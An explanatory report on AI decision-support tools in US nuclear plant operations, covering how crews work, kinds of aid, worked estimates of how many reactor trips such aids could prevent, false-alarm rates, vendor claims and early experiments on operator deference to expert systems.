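# AI decision support in nuclear plant operations: whether it reduces incidents, and whether operators defer to it

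## How nuclear operators work and what AI aids do for them

AI decision support in a nuclear power plant is software that detects, diagnoses, predicts or recommends, but leaves decisions and actions, such as moving valves or control rods, to a person. It might warn an engineer that a pump bearing is running warmer than it should, or find the report of a similar fault at another plant ten years earlier. American utilities have adopted these aids quickly since 2024. Supporters expect fewer incidents (unplanned events that affected safety or could have) and fewer unplanned shutdowns, which interrupt a plant's output even when safety is not in question. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, caution that people check a machine less when it is usually right, and may then follow it when it is wrong. How much either point matters depends largely on who uses the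 aid and when.

### The control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators individually. *Conditions of licenses*, an NRC regulation that applies to every power reactor, allows nobody else to work the controls. Whenever a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed person must be at the controls. NRC training slides show the usual chain of command. A shift manager oversees a control room supervisor, and both hold senior licences. Below them, the rest of the licensed crew consists of one operator at the reactor controls and one or more balance-of-plant operators, who look after the turbine, the feedwater and the rest of the steam side. Non-licensed operators work equipment out in the plant and report what they find by telephone or radio. A shift technical advisor advises the crew when something abnormal happens and, at other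 times, may give a second opinion on whether degraded equipment is still fit for service.

Most shifts are quiet, and operators spend them running tests, writing log entries and authorizing maintenance. When a measured value crosses its limit, a horn sounds and a window lights up on the panel. The operator silences the horn, reads the alarm out and opens the response procedure for that alarm, which lists the probable causes and the checks that tell them apart. For many alarms, the response ends there. If the plant is moving away from normal conditions, the supervisor turns to an abnormal operating procedure, which covers one type of problem, such as the loss of a feedwater pump, and is meant to stabilize the plant while it is still running.

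Crews switch to emergency operating procedures once the reactor has tripped, or should have. A trip, or scram, is a rapid shutdown in which control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Protection circuits start a trip automatically when enough independent sensors show that the plant has passed a limit, and an operator can start one by hand. The rods cannot stop radioactive decay, which at first still produces heat equal to about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, so after a trip the crew works mainly to keep the fuel covered with water and carry the heat away. The supervisor reads each step aloud, and an operator carries it out and reports what the instruments show. The technical advisor separately monitors a short list of safety functions, in case the procedure does not match the plant's actual condition.

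Much of this arrangement dates back to the accident at the second unit of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The main feedwater pumps stopped, and the turbine and then the reactor tripped, as they should have. A relief valve opened on the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, and then stuck open. A lamp on the control panel went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut, but the lamp showed only that the control system had stopped signalling it to stay open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, the level in the pressuriser read high because steam was forming elsewhere in the system. The crew, who had been trained to avoid overfilling the pressuriser, cut back the emergency water that had started automatically. About half the core melted. A high temperature downstream of the valve and rising pressure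 in the tank that caught the discharge were evidence throughout that the valve was open, but these signs were scattered among more than a hundred alarms.

The changes made after the accident addressed the crew's understanding of the plant as much as its hardware. According to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), the rules before the accident required only an operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call; a 1983 rule set minimum numbers of licensed staff for every shift. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that a crew could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first having to identify the type of accident. They also installed a safety parameter display, a forerunner of today's control-room aids, which gathers on one computer screen the few values that show whether the core is safe.

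The technical advisor came out of the same reforms and is, in a sense, a human decision aid who assesses the plant independently, from outside the chain of command, and says what seems to be wrong. The position is no longer universal. According to the NRC guidance, the agency's staff accepted a design without a dedicated advisor from NuScale, a developer of small reactors. The staff had reviewed a control-room validation test and an analysis of the operators' tasks, and the design relied less on operator action and left ample time to call for help. According to the same guidance, advanced automation is expected to change the roles and probably the size of crews in both existing and new plants.

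### Four kinds of aid

Suppliers sell very different products as AI for nuclear operations. The differences that matter to a crew are the software's inputs, its outputs and who reads them.

| Kind of aid | Takes in | Puts out | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment monitoring | Sensor readings over weeks or months | A warning that a machine is leaving its normal pattern, sometimes a forecast | Equipment engineers, maintenance planners |
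| Alarm and fault diagnosis | Live readings and alarms, plus a model of how the components connect | A named fault, or a ranked list of candidates | Control-room operators, system engineers |
| Procedure guidance | Live readings and the written procedures | The step that applies now, and whether its conditions hold | Control room supervisor, operators |
| Document assistant | A typed question and a library of manuals, rules and reports | A written answer with references | Engineers, planners, licensing staff |

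One invented but ordinary fault will serve as an example for all of them. Suppose a strainer in the oil supply of a main feedwater pump begins to clog, so the bearing gets a little less oil each day and warms up.

The monitoring aid should detect the problem first. Its model, which the supplier has fitted to about a year of healthy running, estimates what the bearing temperature should be at the current pump speed, flow and room temperature, and the aid subtracts that estimate from the reading. Suppose the bearing is at 71°C and the model's estimate is 66°C. The control-room alarm is set at 95°C, so it is far from sounding, but a five-degree gap that persists for three days is enough for the aid to send an engineer a warning. The choice of threshold is a compromise. If it is too tight, the aid sends false warnings and engineers learn to ignore them, but loosening it gives up the lead time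 that the plant bought the aid for. If the strainer was already half blocked during the year of "healthy" data, the model was fitted to the fault as if it were normal running.

The engineer writes a condition report, the form a plant uses to record anything amiss, and asks the document assistant whether this model of pump has had warm bearings before. Most such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds the passages in the library that best match the question and a language model writes an answer from them, with references. Here the assistant returns an old report from another plant, where the cause was a clogged strainer and the repair took an afternoon. The language model may misstate a passage, which the engineer can catch by opening the reference. The search may also miss the one report that mattered, which the engineer can't catch this way because the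 answer won't cite it.

The planners book the repair for the following weekend, but on the Thursday night before it, oil pressure drops, vibration rises and three alarms come in together. A diagnosis aid compares the readings with what the pump's design and physics allow. A temperature reading that climbs alone suggests a bad sensor. When temperature and vibration climb while oil pressure falls downstream of the strainer but holds steady upstream, few explanations remain, and the aid ranks a blocked strainer first. Argonne National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, has built a tool of this sort called PRO-AID. Nuclear News' *Making AI fit for purpose* (2024) describes Argonne's work on joining a diagnostic tool to a language model, so that operators would get a plain explanation of the fault in real time.

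The supervisor now opens the abnormal procedure for feedwater trouble. A procedure aid displays it on a screen, fills in the live values, marks the crew's current step and monitors conditions that apply throughout, such as the steam generator water level at which the crew must trip the reactor. The crew lowers power until the other pump can carry the load alone, then stops the failing one. If the pump had seized first, the water level might have dropped too fast for the crew to prevent a reactor trip, and the aid would then have displayed the emergency procedure instead. Aids like this can run entirely on programmed rules, without machine learning. France's N4 reactors, at Chooz and Civaux, have used computerised procedures since the 1990s.

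Long before the first alarm, an engineer and a planner, neither of them in the licensed crew, had acted on the output of two aids. Whether Thursday night's events happened depended on how they used that output.

### What plants use in late 2026

*IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted; Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces much of the article. The tools mostly handle paperwork. A plant must document how it complies with the rules and how it responds to every defect, even a crack in the pavement, and staff use the software to search those records and draft new ones. People oversee the two language-model products that the magazine discusses, and neither product helps run the reactor.

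One of the two is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the Californian company Atomic Canyon has offered to the whole US fleet since August 2026. Atomic Canyon developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which utilities inspect one another's safety performance; the research institute EPRI; and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes a Knowledge Assistant, which answers plain-language questions from NRC guides, INPO standards and EPRI reports, and an Operating Experience Assistant for records of past events. Answers include in-text citations. The assistants went through a six-month pilot, and Nuclear Engineering International lists Constellation Energy, which owns 21 reactors at 12 plants, among the early users.

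NIVA may expand from looking things up to something closer to diagnosis. Austin's slides for EPRI at an NRC symposium, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), listed decision support and safety compliance among the pilot's aims, alongside knowledge retrieval. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that a troubleshooting tool is in development.

The other product comes from Nuclearn, which counts more than 65 US partners, many of them conventional plants. GPS Daily's *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations*, which relays the supplier's own account from June 2025, says its model is also used in Canada and the United Kingdom and credits it with solving a feedwater pump problem. Some utilities adopted AI tools on their own. Diablo Canyon, in California, took an earlier Atomic Canyon tool in 2024. Communications of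 the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* reports that the aim was to cut document searches from hours to seconds. Southern Nuclear has built its own agents on Microsoft's Copilot, according to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*.

There is less of a record for AI tools that don't work with documents. Blue Wave AI Labs has machine-learning tools running at two Constellation plants, Peach Bottom and Limerick, after a $6 million project with federal support. These tools make predictions rather than converse, so they are closest to the monitoring kind, but they focus on the reactor core. Nuclear Engineering International says that they support the design of fuel reloads and the management of the fuel cycle. The Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* presents them chiefly as a way to save money and fuel, and says that Constellation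 plans to extend them to more of its boiling-water reactors. Argonne's diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, had not yet entered a commercial nuclear plant when the *Wall Street Journal* covered it in April 2025, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*

The headline count of reactors doesn't show how widely each plant uses AI. A plant that has "accepted AI" may have a few licensing engineers using a search tool, or it may have given every planner an AI assistant. An aid can also affect safety decisions without being connected to the controls. Suppose the engineer with the warm bearing asks how long the pump may run in that state, and the assistant cites a limit for a different model of pump. The repair is then scheduled for the wrong week, and the licensed crew has to deal with the consequences.

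### Two views of the same aid, and what deference means

Supporters of AI aids point to how much plants already miss. Experienced staff spend tens of hours on condition reports, which cover everything from broken office chairs to leaking pipes, and Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* notes that sorting them by hand and by judgement lets errors through. Idaho National Laboratory built its MIRACLE tool to do that sorting. The workforce is also shrinking as equipment ages, so the staff who remember earlier faults, such as a clogged strainer, may have retired. An aid that detects a failing bearing weeks ahead lets staff fix it in an afternoon, avoiding a possible reactor trip and the emergency procedures that the crew would then have to follow. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's founder, told Axios that the purpose is to let workers do more, not to replace them. Some officials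 would go beyond decision support. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that a Department of Energy scientist set out a future of plants run by AI at a symposium in December 2025.

The human factors objection predates these products. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails, a task people do badly and lose the skill for as they stop practising. Applied to AI aids, her argument implies that more reliable advice gives staff fewer chances to catch errors and leaves them less ready when one occurs. Other critics worry about haste. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) points out that AI companies want between five and fifty gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years, and that the companies are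 pressing for nuclear power to move faster. The report mainly criticises the weakening of nuclear regulation rather than engineers' search tools, but an industry under that pressure has less time to find out how its staff use new software.

Both camps can agree that the aids are right most of the time, but they disagree about what people do when the aids are wrong. Deference means acting on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a warning, without checking other evidence. Deference is not in itself a mistake, since a supervisor who defers to a correct diagnosis saves several minutes and loses nothing. Two habits contribute to it. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine too little because it is usually right. Automation bias is giving its output more weight than the evidence warrants, and it can affect even someone who is looking directly at a contrary reading.

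When the machine is wrong, deference produces one of two errors. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the feedwater pump example, if the monitoring aid's baseline for normal operation came from data recorded while the strainer was already clogging, its control room display stays green. The balance-of-plant operator could call up the bearing temperature and see it climbing shift after shift, but the green display gives him no particular reason to check, so he learns of the problem only when the alarm sounds.

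An error of commission is following wrong advice despite available evidence against it. Suppose the pump has begun to fail and the water level in a steam generator is dropping. The diagnosis aid reports a faulty level sensor. Two other sensors on the same panel show the same fall, which a single bad sensor could not explain, but the crew accepts the diagnosis and sends for a technician. The level reaches its limit and the reactor trips. The crew at Three Mile Island made a similar error without a software aid when they believed a lamp and attributed the high temperature behind the valve to an old leak.

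## Working out how many shutdowns AI advice could prevent

The failing feedwater pump could have tripped its reactor. Actual trips are rare at any one American plant, so even an excellent aid has few to prevent, and some of those give no warning that software could detect.

### How often reactors trip, and why

NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an industry website's tally of reports to the NRC, lists 779 trips at US power reactors from January 2011 to 10 November 2026, including 19 in 2026. The yearly total peaked at 69 in 2013 and averaged 41 over the last five full years. Across 94 reactors, that average is about 0.44 trips per reactor per year, or roughly one every 27 months.

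Idaho National Laboratory's figures go back further, to 1988. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, counted 46, 42 and 41 initiating events in 2020, 2021 and 2022. An initiating event is an unplanned event that forces a running reactor to shut down, and a single shutdown can fall into more than one of their categories. The most common category is the general transient, in which the cause of the shutdown did not directly impair the systems that remove decay heat. Their data give an average of 0.96 general transients per year of reactor operation over 1988–2022, 0.48 over the last ten of those years and 0.40 in 2022. The decline over the last ten years is statistically clear for pressurised-water reactors, the more common US design (p = 0.009), but not for boiling-water reactors (p = 0.16). Losses of feedwater show no clear trend either.

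In its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO likewise says that unplanned and extended shutdowns have "decreased markedly". The fleet was therefore already improving before plants began using the new aids.

Only some unplanned shutdowns are trips. NukeWorker's *Fall 2025 recap* lists 38 forced outages that season, of which 22 were trips. If an aid's warning leads the crew to shut down in an orderly way and so avoid a trip, the plant has one trip fewer but just as many unplanned shutdowns. The outage is probably shorter and cheaper, but a supplier who counts trips and a utility that counts forced outages will report different results.

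The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a different measure, the share of possible output that plants lose to unplanned causes. Its *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor* for 2022–2024 was 0.4 per cent in China, 3.0 per cent in Canada and 15.2 per cent in France. The French figure was high largely because the operator, EDF, kept reactors shut while it inspected and repaired cracked pipes. An aid that monitors pump bearings would have prevented almost none of that loss.

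Neither US count divides trips by cause. Johnson and Ma sort them by their effect on the plant. In 2022, 34 of the 41 trips were general transients, five were losses of feedwater and two were losses of the condenser, which cools spent steam. A trip caused by a clogged strainer could therefore fall into the same category as one caused by someone flipping the wrong switch. In South Korea, human error caused 14 per cent of unplanned trips over a recent decade, according to operating records.

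Any such percentage depends on how far back the classifier traces each event. At the Cooper plant in Nebraska, staff started a service-water pump in August 2022, and about six hours later a bearing temperature alarm sounded. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports that someone had overtightened a nut while replacing the pump four weeks earlier, and that the work instructions had left out the manufacturer's directions. One analyst could classify the event as equipment failure, another as human error and a third as bad procedures. The reactor did not trip, but the same ambiguity affects trips, so the Korean figure of 14 per cent may leave out many faults that began with human error.

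Weather is easier to classify, because even plenty of warning does not stop a storm from bringing down power lines. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) attributes 33 per cent of US plants' losses of outside power in 2009–2023 to weather, up from 16 per cent in 1987–2008.

### The ceiling on benefit

The most that an aid could prevent is the product of four numbers, worked out for each cause of trips and then added together:

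share of trips × share with a detectable warning × chance that the aid detects it × chance that staff act in time

Each number applies only to the cases left after the previous one. The third, for instance, is the chance that the aid detects a fault that gives a sign. Including faults that give no sign would count them against the aid twice.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, equipment failure causes 60 per cent of trips. In 40 per cent of those, a sensor reading drifts beforehand; the rest are sudden, as when a circuit card fails without warning. The aid detects 70 per cent of the drifts, and staff repair or isolate the machine in time in 80 per cent of the detected cases. The aid would therefore prevent 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 13 per cent, of all trips. The table adds other causes. Its numbers are also invented, except the 14 per cent for human error, which is the Korean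 figure.

| Cause | Share of trips | Gives a detectable warning | Aid detects it | Staff act in time | Share of all trips prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 60% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 13.4% |
| Human error | 14% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0% |
| Weather and grid faults | 16% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9% |
| Everything else | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| All causes | 100% | | | | 15.5% |

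The US fleet has 41 trips a year, and 15.5 per cent of that is about six. For a single reactor, that is 0.07 trips avoided a year, or one in about fifteen years. A plant manager who sees no trips in the five years after buying the aid has therefore learned almost nothing about whether it works.

Better software has a limited effect on the total. Even if the aid detected every drifting machine, the equipment row would rise only from 13 to 19 per cent, because 60 per cent of equipment failures in the example give no sign beforehand. Raising the share that does give a sign usually means fitting more sensors, which is slower and more expensive than improving a model. The last factor depends on the plant's organisation, since a warning is of little use if the spare part arrives after the machine has failed.

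The 0.4 is also probably too high. Plant staff already inspect their machines on foot, analyse the oil and measure vibration, and many plants run older monitoring software. Trips still occur when these efforts fail to prevent them, so sudden or hidden faults probably make up a larger share of trips than of equipment failures in general. An aid's detection rate on faults that engineers already know how to find therefore overstates what it would add.

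Finally, this calculation includes only benefits. An aid can also cause trips by leading a crew to take the wrong action or by prompting unnecessary maintenance. Maintenance can introduce faults; the nut at Cooper was overtightened during a pump replacement.

### From a reading to a warning

The second and third factors depend on how equipment monitoring works. The aid predicts the feedwater pump's bearing temperature from pump speed, flow and room temperature. Adding oil temperature to these inputs would partly hide a failing bearing, because the bearing heats the oil and so raises the prediction along with the reading.

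Engineers call the gap between reading and prediction the residual:

residual = measured value − predicted value

A healthy machine's residuals scatter around zero. Whether the warm bearing's 5°C residual in the earlier example is unusual depends on how widely they scatter. If their standard deviation is 1.5°C, then 5°C is more than three standard deviations above zero. Residuals that follow a bell curve exceed that three-standard-deviation mark about once in 740 readings.

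The threshold here is three standard deviations, or 4.5°C. The aid waits three days before sending a warning, which screens out passing disturbances but also uses up time the planners may need.

Diagnosis uses several residuals together. Some aids compare the pattern of residuals with recorded examples of past faults, and others work from the physics of the machine. An aid that only calculates residuals can show that something has changed, but the engineer must find out what.

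The plant gains lead time, the interval between the aid's warning and the point when the crew would have to act anyway. Suppose the clogged strainer adds one degree a day. The residual passes 4.5°C on the fifth day, and the aid issues its warning about three days later. The ordinary control-room alarm, set at 95°C, would sound on day 29. The engineer therefore has about three weeks, which is enough time to order a part and schedule the repair for a quiet weekend.

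Many faults speed up as they develop. If the residual starts at one degree and doubles every two days, it crosses the threshold at about the same time as before, but the bearing reaches 95°C on the tenth day. After the three-day wait, a little over two days remain, so the repair may come too late even though the aid detected the fault just as well. A plant therefore needs the supplier to quote a lead time as well as a detection rate.

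### What the national laboratories have tested

Idaho National Laboratory has worked on this problem with the utility PSEG Nuclear, using circulating water pumps at two plant sites. These pumps push river or sea water through the condenser, and a plant that loses enough of them has to cut power or trip. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used temperature and vibration measurements to distinguish healthy operation from faults such as waterbox fouling, in which debris clogs the chamber where cooling water enters the condenser. In the approach they describe, one model diagnoses the machine's current condition. If it finds an early fault, a second model estimates the time left before failure, and planners use that estimate to schedule the repair.

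Walker and colleagues measured performance by recall, the proportion of actual faults that a model identifies. Recall corresponds to the third factor in the ceiling calculation, and it is the right thing to measure first. But it does not count false alarms, so a model that called every pump faulty would have perfect recall. They also trained models on data with twice as many healthy records as fouling records, and then with five times as many. In a working plant, healthy readings outnumber faulty ones by thousands to one, so a model that does well on the balanced mixture may still send engineers many useless warnings.

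The same project produced VIPER, a display that combines sensor trends, work orders and condition reports and shows the model's diagnosis with some explanation of its reasoning. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) show it on four test cases: one healthy system, two with waterbox fouling and one with a fault in the pump's diffuser, the part that slows the water as it leaves the impeller. These cases can show an engineer how to use the tool, but four are too few to establish its accuracy, because a tool that was right half the time would get all four right once in sixteen attempts. Yamani and colleagues also discuss adding a chat interface based on a language model, and warn that users who don't notice a wrong answer may draw wrong conclusions about the plant.

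Walker and colleagues left open whether people make better maintenance decisions with the model than without it. They proposed testing this by comparing a display that includes the model's recommendation with one that omits it. Until someone runs that comparison in a working maintenance department, any estimate of the fourth factor, whether staff act in time, is a guess.

Argonne's PRO-AID is a physics-based tool. Its name stands for Parameter-Free Reasoning Operator for Automated Identification and Diagnosis, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. Reasoning from physics is useful in this industry because serious failures are so rare that a plant may have no recorded example for a model to learn from. It still depends on the sensors, though, and can't distinguish between two faults that would produce the same readings. The accounts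 of PRO-AID, like those of VIPER, describe what the tool does and how it presents its results, but include no count of shutdowns avoided at a commercial plant.

AI models may also be less accurate in a plant than in the laboratory. Most research models for diagnosing abnormal events are trained on data from simulators, whose signals are cleaner than a plant's. When researchers added 2 per cent random noise to the data for one such neural network, its accuracy fell by 55 per cent. The usual remedies are to smooth the signals and train the model on noisy examples. A buyer should ask to see results on the plant's own recorded data after the supplier has applied these remedies.

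### Eight real faults among 1,008 warnings

Even a good detector is hard to use when faults are rare. In another invented plant, an aid checks 400 machines on each of 250 working days, which makes 100,000 checks a year. Ten machines develop a fault, and the aid catches eight. It gives a false warning in only 1 per cent of its checks on healthy machines, but that still produces about 1,000 false warnings a year.

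The engineers therefore receive 1,008 warnings a year, about four each working day, of which eight are real. Any one warning has a 0.8 per cent chance of being real, so an engineer who dismissed them all unread would be right about 99 per cent of the time. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that the aid detects 80 per cent of faults and classifies 99 per cent of checks correctly.

If residuals follow a bell curve, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate corresponds to a threshold of about 2.3 standard deviations, and raising the threshold to three cuts the false warnings to about 135. Suppose the aid then catches seven faults instead of eight. One warning in twenty is now real, which an engineer might tolerate. Requiring the residual to stay high for three days would cut a 1 per cent error rate to one in a million if errors on different days were independent, but in practice they are not.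 A sensor that reads high on Monday because its calibration has drifted will also read high on Tuesday and Wednesday, and a model trained without data from a hot August may be wrong for the whole month.

One remedy Walker and colleagues discuss is to measure how far new readings are from the model's training data. In that hot August, the aid could then flag its prediction as doubtful instead of sending a confident warning about a healthy pump.

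False warnings can lower the ceiling by making engineers slow to open warnings. If the chance that staff act in time falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the equipment row drops from 13 per cent to under 7, even though the software is unchanged. Acting on false warnings can also cause trips. Suppose that staff open up a healthy machine after one false warning in a hundred, or ten times a year, and that each unnecessary job has a 0.5 per cent chance of introducing a fault that trips the reactor. The aid then causes 0.05 trips a year, offsetting most of the 0.07 it prevents.

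The two faults that the aid missed in the first version produce no warning for anyone to dismiss. If engineers have stopped checking trends themselves because the aid does it for them, these faults may develop further than they would have before the plant bought the aid.

### Testing claims of shutdowns avoided

Suppliers' figures seldom allow for any of this. Oxmaint's *Nuclear Power Plant Predictive Maintenance Software*, a sales page, says that nuclear operators who use predictive maintenance report 35–50 per cent less unplanned downtime. It names no operators and gives no comparison. The ceiling calculation gives a rough check. If equipment failure accounts for 60 per cent of the total, the other three factors must average about 0.84 each for a 35 per cent cut and about 0.94 for a 50 per cent cut. Almost every failure would have to give a sign, the aid would have to detect nearly all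 the signs, and staff would have to act in time on nearly all of those. The claim isn't impossible, because downtime is not the same as trips and an aid can also shorten an outage by getting a spare part ordered early, but the page does not give the evidence needed to support it.

Nuclearn has been more careful in its claims about Equipment AI, which it launched in July 2026. The product combines sensor data with operator logs, work orders, condition reports and procedures, so that an engineer can investigate an alarm in one place. Nuclearn (2026) says that it is live at several plants and that staff there are seeing "significant improvements in alarm response time and diagnosis speed". The company does not claim that the product has prevented any shutdowns, and it does not name the plants, give the times before and after using the product, or say who measured them.

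Bringing scattered records together could plausibly speed up diagnosis, but that affects only the last factor, and only where time was short. If an engineer had three weeks to find the right answer and used to find it in two days, finding it in ten minutes saves labour but doesn't prevent a shutdown. Nuclearn also offers the product as a way to separate nuisance alarms from real ones. Such an aid can mislabel a real alarm as a nuisance, and average response time would not reveal the error. A plant would have to review the dismissed alarms and count how many turned out to matter.

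Energy News' *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (2025) reports an earlier, more specific Nuclearn claim that the company's Gamma2 model solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant. Staff already knew about the fault, so Gamma2 did not detect it. The useful comparison is with what the plant's engineers or the pump's manufacturer would have found in the same period. An auxiliary feedwater pump also normally stands idle until the main supply fails, so repairing one could make the plant safer after a trip but would rarely prevent the trip.

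A count of avoided shutdowns is more credible if someone other than the supplier did the counting and wrote the rule for what counted before seeing the results. Estimating what would have happened without the aid is harder. Suppose a plant reports that its aid caught eight failing machines and so avoided eight shutdowns. An engineer finds that the monthly vibration survey or an ordinary alarm would have caught five of them in time. In two of the other three cases, the crew could have lowered power and switched to a standby pump. That leaves one avoided shutdown, and even that is a judgement about what would have happened. Past failures of the same type of machine at plants without the aid are a better guide than the opinion of the person who bought the aid.

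The national count for 2026 can't show whether AI tools prevented shutdowns either. The fleet had 19 trips by 10 November, compared with about 35 at the average rate of the previous five years. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a drop that large, and it came in the year when most US plants accepted AI tools. But most of those tools handle documents, and NIVA became available to the whole fleet only in August. Trips had also fallen a long way from their 2013 peak before any of these products were on sale. Better maintenance, a mild year for storms or other changes could have contributed, and a fleet total can't separate their effects from any effect of AI. Comparing plants with and without an aid would give better evidence, but trips are so rare that it would take many reactors and several years.

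### Why fewer trips need not mean less risk

Every trip relies on equipment that is normally on standby. At Waterford, in Louisiana, a main transformer failed and caught fire in March 2024, and the reactor tripped. Hunter recounts that the fire damaged a second transformer, so one set of safety equipment lost its normal supply and an emergency diesel generator had to power it. The automatic feedwater control did not respond properly, and operators had to reduce the flow by hand. Everything important worked, and NRC analysts estimated that such an event has about a 6 in a million chance of damaging the core. An aid that detected the failing transformer a month earlier would have prevented both the outage and that risk.

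Most trips are much less eventful. The NRC looks each year for accident precursors, events or equipment faults that raised the chance of core damage by at least about one in a million. Since 1988, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the threshold for trips has screened out uncomplicated ones, in which no safety equipment was lost, because most carry relatively little risk. Hunter found ten precursors for 2024. Only two were trips, both at South Texas. The other eight were faults that would have kept equipment from working properly if the plant had needed it, and six of them involved emergency diesel generators or their ventilation. Most of the faults had existed for about three months or longer.

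Hunter counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 per cent of the total risk. If an aid had prevented dozens of ordinary trips but neither of those two events, the trip rate would have fallen a great deal and the risk of an accident would have barely changed.

AI advice could also reduce accident risk without preventing any shutdowns. Diesel generators are hard to monitor because they run mainly during tests, so a model has few hours of operation to learn from. But where inspectors had found fault with a plant's performance, the most important precursors were usually traced to inadequate procedures or to a corrective action programme that had not dealt with known problems. A document assistant that connected three old condition reports about the same gasket could reduce accident risk, but if it prevented no trips, the benefit would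 not appear in the scram statistics.

A trip is also the plant's main protection, and operators often start one deliberately. Of the 779 trips that NukeWorker lists, operators started 315, or 40 per cent. Some of these came moments before the automatic system would have acted, and some followed a procedure that required the crew to trip the reactor. An aid could reduce that number by warning crews earlier, which would give them gentler options, or by leading them to wait.

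This makes advice to keep running the most dangerous advice an aid can give, and also the advice a plant has most reason to welcome. Oxmaint, a supplier, estimates that an unplanned outage costs $1.5 million to $2.8 million a day. That may be high, but supervisors know that tripping the reactor is expensive. Suppose the aid indicates that a falling water-level reading comes from a faulty sensor, or that a noisy pump will last until the weekend. Correct advice saves the plant several days of output, but if the advice is wrong, the crew faces the same failure later, with less water in the steam generator or a second machine damaged. Mistaken advice to shut down costs money and puts the plant through a trip it was built to handle.

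Even rare wrong advice could cancel the safety benefit of preventing trips. If an ordinary trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, the aid that prevents 0.07 trips a year at one reactor lowers the risk by 7 in 100 million a year. Hunter's list for 2024 includes a relief valve at South Texas that was out of order for a year and, by a preliminary estimate, added 3 in a million to the risk. If deference to the aid let one fault of that size go unrepaired about every forty years, the reactor would be no safer than before, though it would still trip less often.

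## Testing operators with an aid that gives correct advice

An aid that gives correct advice can still make no difference, because the crew might have found the answer just as quickly without it, or the display might take longer to read than the instruments. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tested whether such aids help by giving operators or students a simulated fault and comparing those who had a working aid with those who had none. In most of these experiments, people did better with the aid. There is good evidence that they finish faster and find the work easier, but much weaker evidence that they make fewer mistakes.

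### Expert systems in the control room

In one of the first tests, 28 reactor operators did no better with a decision aid than without it. Engineers in Idaho had built the aid, called the response tree. It was an early expert system, meaning software that applies rules written by specialists. According to *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators*, it assessed a reactor's condition after an accident and recommended corrective actions. *Response tree evaluation* describes the experiment, in which the operators had to line up a piping system to inject coolant and stop the temperature rising in a simulated reactor.

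Results were better for DISKET, an expert system for diagnosing alarms that the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute developed. Researchers tested it in the spring of 1991 at Halden, a Norwegian reactor research centre that several countries fund. They used a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a control room driven by a model of the whole plant. Endestad, Holmstroem and Volden (1992), in *Effects on operators' problem solving behaviour*, report that operators diagnosed disturbances better with DISKET. Operators with the aid took a direct, narrow route to a diagnosis, while those without it searched much more widely around the plant.

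A narrow search is efficient when the suggested fault is the real one, but an operator who looks more widely is more likely to notice a second fault or evidence that the suggestion is wrong. Halden's staff knew of this risk before the 1991 experiment. *Report of Foreign Travel of H. E. Knee* (1989), an account of a visit from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, notes experimental evidence that operators were "blindly relying" on DISKET's diagnosis without verifying it, but gives no figures. Someone at the meeting suggested that better training could reduce the effect. At the time, Halden drew its participants from about 18 operators of its own research reactor, which has no turbine, so much of the simulated plant was unfamiliar to them and they had more reason than most to rely on an aid.

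Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, started from the view that nobody could predict the effect of such an aid. It might give operators useful information, but it might also leave them with too little to do, or with one more system to understand and check. They built a diagnosis aid for a simulated nuclear plant and compared its users with a control group in a model of an ordinary control room. The aided group did better on faults with several simultaneous causes and on faults they had not practised in training. An aid would plausibly help most with those faults, because memory and drill help least with them.

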